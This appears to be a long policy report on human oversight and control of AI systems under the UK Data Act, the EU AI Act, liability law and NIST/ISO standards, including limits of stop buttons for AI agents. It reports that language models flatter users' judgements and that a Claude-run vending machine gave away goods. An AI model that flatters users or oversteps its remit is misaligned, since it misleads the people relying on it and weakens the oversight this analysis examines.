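The AI helped the humans, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. In one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, people spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When the task was identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI.

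So an officer who is less accurate than the program will probably make the bank's decisions less accurate. Giving the officer more information about the program may not help much, since neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference across the experiments.

The results don't settle whether human review is worthwhile, because review isn't only meant to improve average accuracy. A program could outperform the officer overall and still be wrong about nearly every self-employed applicant, and an officer who caught only those errors would be very useful. The results also varied enormously between experiments. The participants included doctors, students and online workers, and the laboratory tasks may not resemble the work of a real lending department. In over 95% of the systems the human made the final decision, and only three experiments tested a division of the work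 that the researchers had fixed beforehand.

The AI systems in these experiments are now old. The World Economic Forum article illustrates the change with GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts score about 65%. The best GPT-4 result was 39% when researchers released the test in late 2023, and the leading model scored roughly 94% in 2026. AI probably outperforms its reviewers in many more tasks than it did then, and human review reduced accuracy most where AI outperformed the reviewers.

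The meta-analysis doesn't support Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. The loss is relative to the AI working alone. Where the AI was better than the humans, the gain over humans working alone was larger, at 0.74. A bank that gives its unaided officers a good program should still expect better decisions.

Newer systems may also make independent judgement harder by agreeing with their users. *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) cites a recent study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, and the users trusted the flattering models more. For example, a loan officer who asks a chatbot to check a decision may just be told that it was a good one.

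### Britain's new test

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, so an officer's involvement should be less likely to qualify as meaningful if the officer merely confirms a score.

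The Act also lets organisations make most decisions that fail the test without relying on one of the old exceptions, though restrictions remain, chiefly for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must instead inform the person, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the regulator as saying that the law has moved from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

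The government thought the old rules were too complex and wanted to help businesses work efficiently, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. In a House of Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, Lord Clement-Jones objected that the change leaves individuals to enforce their rights, whereas companies previously had to justify automation. The objection is strong, since a right to challenge helps only people who know they have something to challenge, while a prohibition also protects people who never complain.

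"Meaningful" is a better word than "solely", but its meaning is not fixed. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare whether there is meaningful involvement in particular kinds of case. For the intelligence services, Parliament chose a much weaker test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. An officer who can reject a decision by pressing a button has that opportunity even with no time to think, so the decision does not count as entirely automated.

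Organisations also still have a reason to add a reviewer, because the safeguards stop applying once human involvement is meaningful, even if AI strongly influences the result. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, suggests that an older rule could fill this gap for public authorities. It requires officials to take reasonable steps to obtain the information they need. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, the House of Lords ruled against an education secretary who had ordered a council to carry out a school reorganisation without properly finding out whether the council's alternative was workable. Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should therefore look into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case.

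This would require the person who signs to have seen something, but it is an argument about how courts should apply *Tameside*. Courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. The duty to inquire wouldn't apply to a private bank.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants to go much further. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026 after more than a year of taking evidence, it found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often poorly placed to spot risks or prevent harm. The committee wants the duty to prevent harm to rest with whoever is best able to do so, which would tie liability more closely to control.

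*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) lists the main proposals, including an AI Bill, an independent regulator that could take systems off the market, prior approval for high-risk systems and a duty to tell people when AI is in use. Prior approval resembles Green's proposal, with a regulator as the gatekeeper. The government had two months to reply, but according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline passed without any commitments.

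### What a reviewer needs

The committee still supported human review, but wrote that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough", and that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the machine's output. Crick (2026), a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds in *Human rights in the loop* that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act in the time available.

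Crick proposes three tests for human involvement: controllability, authority and contestability. Roughly, someone must be able to change the result in time, the organisation must allow them to, and the person affected must have an effective way to challenge it. If any of the three is missing, the organisation may have handed the decision to the machine while appearing to keep it. Contestability includes the person affected, whom the phrase "human in the loop" leaves out.

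This is a fair reply to Green, and the bird experiment supports it, since people who were good at the task improved on the machine. Employment lawyers describe a similar standard in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, under which the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. An organisation can check whether its reviewers meet this standard by counting how often they overrule the program, or by slipping in a few files with known errors and seeing how many they catch.

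Reviewers' skill is harder to maintain. The World Economic Forum article points out that reviewers learn to judge cases by deciding them, and the system now does that work. The article recommends that reviewers regularly practice without the system, as pilots practice flying without autopilot. Banks adds that reviewers need colleagues to argue with and regular contact with developers.

All of this is expensive. Cutting the officer's load from four hundred files a day to forty would allow twelve minutes for each, but the bank would need ten times as many officers, and it probably bought the program to employ fewer. It could instead reserve human review for doubtful cases and for applicants who ask for it. But even a careful officer sees one file at a time, and a single file doesn't reveal a pattern. The analyst with the monthly figures is far more likely to notice that the program has started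 refusing too many self-employed applicants.

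## Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Under the GDPR, a bank can avoid most of the rules on automated decisions by giving a human a meaningful part in the decisions. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) instead requires that humans be able to oversee high-risk systems, and the duty starts with the company that develops the system. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, education and the courts. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The oversight duties take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

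### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The purpose, set out in paragraph 2, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

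Paragraph 4 contains most of the substance. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | What this amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Oversight |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much | Oversight |
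| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Oversight |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Control over a single decision |
| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation, or stop it safely with a button or similar procedure | Control over the whole system |

Points (d) and (e) describe control, although the Act calls it oversight. Under (d), a recruiter can put one rejected applicant back on the list, and under (e), the recruiter can halt the program for everyone. Neither point lets the overseer fix the program, so if it marks people down for career breaks, it will do so again when somebody switches it back on.

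The title "Human oversight" obscures this difference. A company that pays someone to watch a dashboard has human oversight in the ordinary sense, and its managers may believe it has complied. But the company would still lack (d) and (e), unless it could argue that a power to stop the system was not "appropriate and proportionate" in its case. Article 14 also sets no time limit for stopping a system, although oversight could hardly be effective if the overseer could act only after the harm.

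Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is the only part of Article 14 that requires humans in the loop, since a human on the loop can be enough elsewhere. EU or national law can lift the two-person rule for the police, border control and asylum authorities, whose false matches may do the most damage.

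### What Article 26 requires of deployers

Article 14 binds the provider, who is usually not present when the system fails, so Article 26 places duties on the deployer. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights emerges, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

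"Authority" is the most useful word in the article, because a stop button is of little use to an employee who needs a manager's permission to press it. The provider cannot grant that permission, so control depends on both the provider, which builds the button, and the employer, which decides who may use it.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds a gap between the two articles: a provider must specify oversight measures, but Article 26 does not require the deployer to implement them. This reading seems too strong. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the oversight measures, deployers must follow the instructions, and Article 26 itself mentions the deployer's freedom to organise its resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". A regulator could reasonably treat ignoring the measures as a breach. But the deployer's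 duty is only as demanding as the instructions, so if the provider writes vague ones, the deployer has little to implement.

### Who sees, stops and answers for a hiring filter

Suppose a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants and rejects the lowest-ranked. A supermarket chain buys it and assigns one of its recruiters to oversee it. If the Act's duties already applied, the three questions would have these answers:

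| | Who can see | Who can change or stop it in time | Who must answer, to whom, with what consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company (provider) | Its own tests, and whatever results the chain shares | It can repair or withdraw the program, but may hear of a problem late | The company, to the national market surveillance authority, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
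| Supermarket chain (deployer) | The logs and the results for all its vacancies | It can stop using the program but cannot repair it | The chain, to the same authority with fines on the same scale, and to rejected applicants, who can ask for an explanation or sue for discrimination |
| Recruiter (overseer) | The rankings for the vacancies on their desk | They can override a ranking or halt the program, if the chain has given them the authority | The recruiter, to their employer; the Act sets no penalty |

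Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, use a similar filter to show that seeing the figures clearly may settle little. Their imaginary provider promises that the program will select every group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the program invites four men and three women. The women's rate is 30% and the men's is 40%, so the ratio is 75%, below the promised 80%.

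The recruiter still has to decide whether this is unfair. One more invitation to a woman would have raised the ratio to 100%, so the shortfall could easily be chance. The provider's target does not bind the recruiter either. Article 14 is meant to protect fundamental rights, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistical thresholds. As with the bank's analyst, someone with the figures for every vacancy is better placed to judge, but that person may not be the one named as overseer.

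The chain also has to explain its decisions to rejected applicants, and it may not be able to. Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that businesses often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings or thresholds that produced a particular result. If the software company updated the filter in June, the chain may be unable to reconstruct a rejection from May. The Act requires providers to build automatic logging into high-risk systems, which should help if the logs include those details.

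### The overseer's own liability

The Act directs member states to set penalties for breaches by "operators", which covers providers, deployers, manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. An employee who oversees a system for an employer is not an operator, so the Act creates no fine for the recruiter. A self-employed recruiter who uses the filter on their own authority would be both overseer and deployer, and could be fined.

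The Act doesn't protect the employee from blame either. The chain can still discipline a recruiter under ordinary employment law for missing a run of bad rejections, and a doctor or lawyer who oversees a system may also answer to a professional body. Green's worry that caseworkers will take the blame for a bad algorithm applies here too. The recruiter's best defence is probably Article 26, which requires the chain to provide competence and support. If the chain gave them two hours' training and six hundred applicants a day, it didn't meet that requirement.

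An overseer may risk more by pressing the stop button than by leaving it alone. A recruiter who halts the filter in the week before Christmas will annoy several managers, and the Act does not protect the recruiter if the decision was wrong. EU whistleblower protection covers people who report breaches of the Act, but pressing the stop button does not count as reporting one. A deployer that wanted its overseers to use their authority would have to promise in writing not to punish anyone for a mistaken stop made in good faith.

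### Who must counter automation bias?

Automation bias can be strong even among experts. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Of the errors the clinicians made with AI assistance, the experimenters attributed 45.5% to automation bias.

According to Laux and Ruschemeier, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. The article gives the provider the duty to make overseers aware of this bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think this is only half right. Psychologists have traced the bias to the design of the screen and the way it presents information, which the provider controls, but also to tiredness, workload, training and the social environment, which the deployer controls.

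Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read Articles 14 and 26 together. If the "competence" and "training" in Article 26 include knowing about automation bias, deployers must also make their overseers aware of it, as far as the deployers control its causes. This reading is plausible, as they say, but a deployer could dispute it because Article 26 never mentions automation bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot meet the duty by notification alone, such as a sentence in the manual, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. In their view, a provider that never checks whether its warnings work has not met the standard.

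A breach would be hard to prove because awareness is a state of mind, and one decision rarely reveals it. A recruiter who accepted a bad ranking may have been biased, or may have read the file and agreed. Proof usually takes many decisions, and a re-enactment under experimental conditions would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look at the training materials and the time stamps in the logs. If a recruiter approved fifty rankings at three seconds each, for example, an expert could cite that as evidence that the recruiter didn't read the files.

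Correcting for automation bias can also lead overseers to distrust a program even when it is more accurate than a person, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Since the Act names only automation bias, a provider has some reason to design a screen that encourages overseers to override the program too often. The provider would look compliant, but the extra mistakes would harm the deployer and some well-qualified applicants.

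The Act's risk classification does not account for automation bias. A provider can decide for itself that an Annex III system is not high-risk, for example because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may defer to such a system whatever the provider intended. Bauer reports that the European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines partly address this, since a system remains high-risk if the person added to the process cannot in fact overturn its output. The hiring filter would not qualify for this exemption anyway, because Annex III systems that profile people are always high-risk.

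### How could anyone test compliance?

An auditor who visits the supermarket chain could use a checklist or run an experiment. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares the two approaches. The checklist would turn Article 14 into items such as whether the overseer has received training on the system's limits, whether someone has told them about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. A checklist costs little and is familiar to businesses, but a recruiter can pass every item and still accept every ranking the system produces.

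In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while testers recorded whether the overseers noticed faulty outputs, intervened when they should have and overrode the decisions that needed it. The testers could also compare designs, such as different ways of explaining a ranking, to see which helps most. Laux and Ruschemeier's concern about overcorrection suggests that testers should also count good rankings wrongly overridden, since a recruiter who rejected every ranking would catch every bad one.

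Experiments are expensive and require people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction. The results may not carry over from a hiring office to a hospital, or from one version of the software to the next. Nobody has settled how often to repeat them, for example after every update or whenever a new recruiter starts.

Both methods also need a standard to test against, and some of the Act's aims don't supply one. Fairness, for example, has several definitions, and no system can satisfy all of them at once. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best available. Small firms, by contrast, can't tell whether they comply, and some may give up on a useful system for that reason.

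Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods by running an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer. It might be better to decide when to run one by counting overrides, as for the bank's loan officers. If the recruiter never overrides a ranking, an experiment could show whether the filter is very good or nobody is really checking it.

### AI agents and the stop button

AI agents, which carry out long tasks by taking many actions on their own, make the control in Article 14 harder to provide. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that paragraph 4 presupposes that overseers can follow a system's actions in real time and that someone can halt or reverse them. Agents may work faster than people can read, pass parts of a task to other agents, and take actions that nobody can reverse.

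One example in the paper is a vending machine that Anthropic's Claude ran at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*. It lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The machine was not a high-risk system, and many agents will fall outside Article 14 for the same reason. It still illustrates the difficulty, because someone could have switched the agent off at any time, but doing so would not have recovered the PlayStation it had already given away.

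Gardhouse and colleagues doubt two standard remedies, kill switches and rollbacks. Someone must specify in advance which events trigger a kill switch, but agents often meet situations that nobody foresaw. This objection applies mainly to automatic switches, since a person with a button can respond to an unforeseen event if they notice it soon enough. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to. This objection is stronger, because some actions can't be undone. For example, stopping a hiring agent after it has emailed nine hundred rejections doesn't help the applicants who have already read them.

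A lack of information also hinders oversight. The company that sells an agent must explain the agent's limits to deployers, but it often builds the agent on another company's general-purpose model. The Act does not require that model's developer to disclose enough for the seller to explain those limits. The voluntary Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models lists loss of control as a risk but gives little guidance on stopping agents.

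Read literally, Article 14 bars a provider from selling a high-risk agent that nobody can effectively oversee. Gardhouse and colleagues treat the difficulty of overseeing agents as a sign that the Act suits agents badly, but it may be a reason to keep such agents out of hiring, or to make them wait for approval before they send anything. Waiting for approval would remove much of the speed that makes agents attractive. Providers of hiring systems also assess their own compliance, so the company that wants to sell an agent is the first to judge whether it is controllable.

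### When the duties apply

The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

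| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in Annex I products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market come under the Act's high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A system counts as already on the market if the provider sold even one unit of the same type and model before that date. The software company could therefore sell its first copy of the filter in November 2027 and keep selling that version for years without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, but those for private firms have no final deadline. A provider that redesigned an old filter to give overseers better controls might become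 subject to all the high-risk duties.

The Omnibus also weakened a general duty on staff training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff, and now have to take measures to support its development. Article 26's separate, stricter requirement for trained overseers does not apply until the new dates.

### Who pays for the harm?

Fines go to the state. A person harmed by an AI system has to claim compensation under other laws. The EU planned two directives to make such claims easier, but adopted only one and abandoned the other.

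The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people who had to prove fault. A court could have ordered the provider or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, and could have presumed that the fault caused the system's harmful output. A deployer's failure to monitor or suspend the system as instructed could have counted as the fault, so poor oversight would have led fairly directly to liability. The Commission gave discrimination by AI in recruitment as an example of what the directive was for. The Commission dropped the proposal in its work programme of 11 February 2025, and Bauer notes that nothing has replaced it.

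The surviving law is the recast Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without any need to prove fault, and it counts software as a product. Suppose an AI program misreads a scan and a patient goes untreated. The patient still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but the directive helps in several ways:

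- If the patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer withholds that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

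The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. It also remains liable for defects that arise after the sale from causes within its control, including software updates and failure to supply updates needed for safety. Few AI laws tie liability so closely to control.

A breach of Article 14 could in principle help the patient's claim, since a missing stop function might count as breaking a safety rule. But the article will not apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028, so the patient probably can't rely on it for the first twenty months.

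The rejected job applicant cannot claim compensation under this directive, which covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. The applicant can bring a discrimination claim under older laws, but without the disclosure rules that the abandoned directive would have provided.

### Can a promise to pay prove that oversight is real?

Until the high-risk duties apply, a client who wants a capable human to oversee an AI product has to rely on a contract. Bauer's paper, published in September 2026, presents a mathematical model of such contracts. Its "penalties" are sums that a firm promises its client, not the Act's fines. Its "provider" is a firm that sells expert work done with AI, such as an audit or the reading of a scan. Under the Act, that firm would usually be the deployer.

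The client cannot see whether the firm keeps skilled people who could catch the AI's mistakes, because good work looks the same either way. These skills also fade when the AI is usually right. A firm that keeps such people can prove it by promising a large payment if the work fails, since a firm without them would have to pay too often. Bauer says the market "separates" when such promises let clients tell the two kinds of firm apart.

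| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v | The value of the job |
| L | The sum the firm promises to pay if the work fails and the client can prove it |
| θ₀ | The basic chance that a client can prove a failure |
| ξ | How far the checker relies on the same AI model as the producer |
| κ̄ | The share of AI errors that different models have in common, at its limit |
| m | The multiple of the actual loss that people expect courts to enforce |
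| λ̄ | The most that courts will allow on top of plain compensation |
| F(m) | The share of cases in which a multiple of m is enough for separation |

The chance of proving a failure is θ₀(1 − ξκ̄), which falls as the checker and the producer share more of their mistakes. To cover the client on average, the promised sum L has to be at least v divided by that chance. The smallest multiple that works is therefore

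m_crit = 1 / [θ₀(1 − ξκ̄)].

With θ₀ = 0.8 and ξκ̄ = 0.4, the firm must promise about 2.08 times the loss. But courts may refuse to enforce a promise that large. Since the *Cavendish* case of 2015, English law has treated a clause as an unenforceable penalty if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects.

Bauer makes three assumptions about what courts do:

1. Firms write the largest multiple that the law could allow, 1 + λ̄. A court enforces all of it if it accepts human back-up as a legitimate interest, and otherwise enforces plain compensation, a multiple of 1.
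2. A court accepts that interest exactly when promises of this class would separate the market at the multiple people expect, so when m is at least m_crit.
3. Cases differ in how easily clients can prove failure, and proof is never certain.

The average multiple that courts enforce is then

D(m) = 1 + λ̄F(m).

Expectations are stable only where D(m) = m, meaning that courts do what people expected. Plain compensation (m = 1) always satisfies this condition because no promise can separate the market at that level, so courts see no interest to protect and award no more. If λ̄ is large enough, a high multiple is also stable, with a tipping point between the two.

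For England, Bauer sets λ̄ at 3, because courts there upheld a default interest rate of four times the standard one. The stable multiples are then 1 and 4, and the tipping point is about 1.77. If people expect a multiple of 2, about 46% of cases separate and courts enforce an average multiple of 2.38, so expectations rise towards 4. If people expect 1.5, only about 1% separate, courts enforce roughly 1.03, and expectations fall to 1. The main result is that two countries with the same law and technology could end up in opposite positions because they started with different expectations.

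Insurance also matters, because a firm can't credibly promise more than it could pay. In Bauer's simulation, cover falls from five times the value of a job to one and a half times. A cut of one period does no lasting harm, but if the cut lasts three periods, the enforceable multiple falls to 1 and stays there after the cover returns. When Bauer adds random shocks, the market can recover by luck, but the expected wait is usually very long.

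A computer has checked the proofs that stable points exist and that, without shocks, a market that has fallen below the tipping point stays there. This makes the logic reliable but does not test whether courts behave as assumed. The result depends mostly on the second assumption, and Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no judgment that has recognised human back-up as a legitimate interest. The numbers are calibrated from a few legal sources and an earlier paper of Bauer's, not estimated from data. Firms might also avoid the problem by drafting the payment as a price adjustment, which the English rule on penalties does not cover.

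The model also doesn't show that larger fines under the Act would improve oversight, or that a firm with a generous payment clause has overseers who can stop anything. The clause is at most evidence of control, so a client who wanted to be sure would still have to test the overseers.

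## Control and oversight in NIST and ISO standards

Companies that want evidence of good AI management before a law requires it often turn to technical standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish AI standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes a framework for managing AI risk. These texts are not legally binding by themselves, but customers can write them into contracts, and following certain European standards can count as complying with the AI Act.

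### Two meanings of "control"

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), usually called 42001, covers how an organisation should run its AI work, from writing a policy to auditing the results. The final draft, which national bodies voted on in late 2023, defines a control as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk". According to a note, controls may not always have the intended effect, so a training course can count as a control even if it doesn't work.

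Engineers use the word "control" differently. In ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), or TS 8200, a system is controllable if it "allows a controller to intervene in the functioning of the AI system". TS 8200 takes this concept from ISO/IEC 22989, the shared vocabulary of AI terms that 42001 also uses. Controlling a system means comparing its output with the expected output and correcting any mismatch. The controller can be an authorised human or another "external agent", which may be software.

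TS 8200 acknowledges the clash, noting that the ISO/IEC standard on AI risk management uses "control" for an organisation's ability to restrict risky activities, and that a report on functional safety uses the word in both senses. But TS 8200 also uses the plural "controls" for interventions that a controller applies at a "control point" such as a switch. Using the switch is a control in this sense, whereas in 42001 the term covers a course on how to use it.

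TS 8200 sets two conditions for controllability. The system must show its state to the controller well enough for the controller to act, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. The bank's credit-scoring program meets the first condition only for the analyst and the second only for the engineer, so neither can control it alone.

TS 8200 also covers the handover of control, which takes time and can leave both sides uncertain about what is happening. For example, loan officers who take over from the program need the applicants' files and some idea of which decisions have already gone out. TS 8200 recommends that a handover ideally happen within reasonable limits of time and complexity. It does not specify who should be in charge, so a company could follow it closely and still not know which employee is allowed to intervene.

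### A certificate without a tested stop

Suppose the bank wants a 42001 certificate. An annex to the standard lists reference controls, and the bank must produce a "statement of applicability" that explains which it has adopted and which it has left out. The bank adopts all of them. It writes an AI policy, assigns roles, trains the lending staff, assesses the program's effects on applicants and keeps logs. An auditor reads the records, interviews some staff and finds no problems.

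When the update arrives, the newly trained analyst is still powerless to stop the system. Nobody has rehearsed a stop, because none of the bank's dozens of listed controls is specifically a test of stopping. Having these measures in place has not given the bank the ability to control the system.

A careful bank could have avoided this within the standard by identifying its inability to stop the program as a risk and adding its own control, which 42001 allows. The standard's implementation guidance also suggests giving human reviewers the authority to override a system. The certificate is therefore compatible with good control but weak evidence of it. A customer who wanted better evidence could also ask for the results of a controllability test. TS 8200 has a chapter on these tests, with sample forms for recording the results.

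The standard covers accountability in less detail. According to its introduction, an organisation that conforms "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability". The standard defines the governing body, usually a board, as the people "accountable for the performance and conformance of the organization", but does not specify to whom. Within the organisation, someone must report to top management on how the management system is performing.

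The certification auditor comes closest to a forum in Bovens's sense. The auditor can ask questions, judge the answers and recommend refusing the certificate, which is a consequence for a company whose customers demand certification. But the bank chooses and pays the auditor's firm, and the auditor judges how the bank manages AI, not whether it treated the baker fairly.

### Accountability in the NIST framework

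NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023, lists "accountable and transparent" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The pairing could easily mislead readers into thinking that a company that publishes enough information has achieved both, because the framework explains transparency much more fully than accountability.

The recommendations fall under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Six items bear most directly on who sees, stops and answers.

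| Item | What the organisation should have | What this amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 2 | "Accountability structures" that leave the right people empowered, responsible and trained | Responsibility, in the sense of a duty to do a task |
| Govern 2.3 | Executives who take responsibility for decisions about AI risk | Responsibility, with no forum |
| Govern 3.2 | Policies that separate the roles of those who work with AI and those who oversee it | Oversight |
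| Map 3.5 | Defined, assessed and documented processes for human oversight | Oversight |
| Measure 3.3 | A way for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal results | The beginnings of a forum |
| Manage 2.4 | Mechanisms, and people assigned, to override or switch off a system that isn't working as intended | Control |

None of the six specifies an outside forum or a consequence. The appeal in Measure 3.3 comes closest, since it would give the baker who was refused a loan somewhere to complain. But the bank would presumably hear that appeal itself, and the framework sets no penalty for ignoring it. Under Govern 2.3, the head of lending could take responsibility for the program in a signed memo that nobody outside the bank reads.

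The framework covers control better than its vocabulary suggests. Manage 2.4 addresses both the mechanism for switching a system off and the people who must use it, which many legal texts leave out, though it sets no deadline. Because the item doesn't use the word "oversight", a compliance officer who searched the framework for "human oversight" would find Govern 3.2 and Map 3.5 and write a procedure for each, but could miss Manage 2.4.

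NIST is revising the framework. According to slides from NIST (2026), the Trump administration's AI Action Plan asks the agency to remove references to misinformation and to diversity and equity, among other things. Those deletions would not close the gap in accountability. The separate profile for critical infrastructure, for which NIST published a concept note in April 2026, may be a better place to address it. The operator of a power grid, for example, needs to know who can stop a system within seconds and usually already answers to a regulator.

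### Oversight as control plus monitoring

ISO and IEC are also drafting a standard on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. The draft, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), builds on TS 8200. Its scope is "human control and monitoring of AI systems, which is referred to as human oversight". It reached the enquiry stage in November 2025, and Germany collected comments on it until February 2026.

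Cullen and Brennan's grid for company boards treats control, monitoring and oversight as three separate categories. ISO/IEC 42105 combines control and monitoring and calls the combination oversight. One clear advantage is that the bank could not claim that its analyst, who can watch but not act, provides human oversight. The drawback is that the work of an outside inspector with no power over the system needs another name.

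The definition also conflicts with the older vocabulary, in which ISO/IEC (2022) describes an autonomous system as one that can change its own goal or intended use "without external intervention, control or oversight". The three nouns are listed as alternatives, which would be odd if oversight already included control. A company that follows both texts has to work out from context which meaning applies.

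"Oversight" also has a meaning from corporate governance. Manheim and Homewood cite ISO 37000, a standard on governing organisations, under which overseers must understand what they oversee and make sure that internal controls are well designed and working. They apply the same requirement to AI. Under 42105, a recruiter who watches a hiring filter and can halt it is the overseer. In the governance sense, the overseer is whoever checks that this arrangement works. Both roles are necessary, but a company that calls both "oversight" may fill only one.

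### The European draft standard on human oversight

The AI Act leaves much of the detail of Article 14 to standards written by the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. According to SIST's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a Slovenian catalogue entry for a related standard, products that conform to a standard are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements once the EU's Official Journal has cited it. A provider that followed a cited standard on oversight would therefore start from a strong position in any dispute with a regulator.

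The work has moved slowly. The drafters first planned a single text on logging, transparency and human oversight. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229* (2025), a Serbian catalogue entry, still describes that combined text. In December 2025 Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), said it was still under development and published a practical guideline to help companies in the meantime. By May 2026 the first part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covered only logging. Human oversight became Part 3, and DIN, the German standards body, published the draft of that part on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

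The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows how the drafters divide the subject. They recognise three categories of oversight measure, which would look like this for the supermarket chain's hiring filter:

- retrospective review, where the recruiter checks a sample of last month's rejections;
- alert-triggered intervention, where the program flags an unusual batch and the recruiter steps in;
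- continuous monitoring, where the recruiter follows the rankings as they appear.

Retrospective review can reveal a pattern and lead to a correction, but it cannot prevent the first rejections. The drafters treat it as oversight, so they use the word more broadly than 42105, where oversight includes control. They cover control separately, under the functions that let a person disregard, override or reverse an output, or bring the system to a safe state. These functions closely follow points (d) and (e) of Article 14.

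The draft also has a heading on the "reaction timeframe", which could supply a way to measure "effective" oversight that Article 14 lacks. It would do so if a provider had to work out how quickly a fault could cause harm and show that a person could act within that time. For a filter that sends rejections overnight, someone might have to approve each batch before it goes out.

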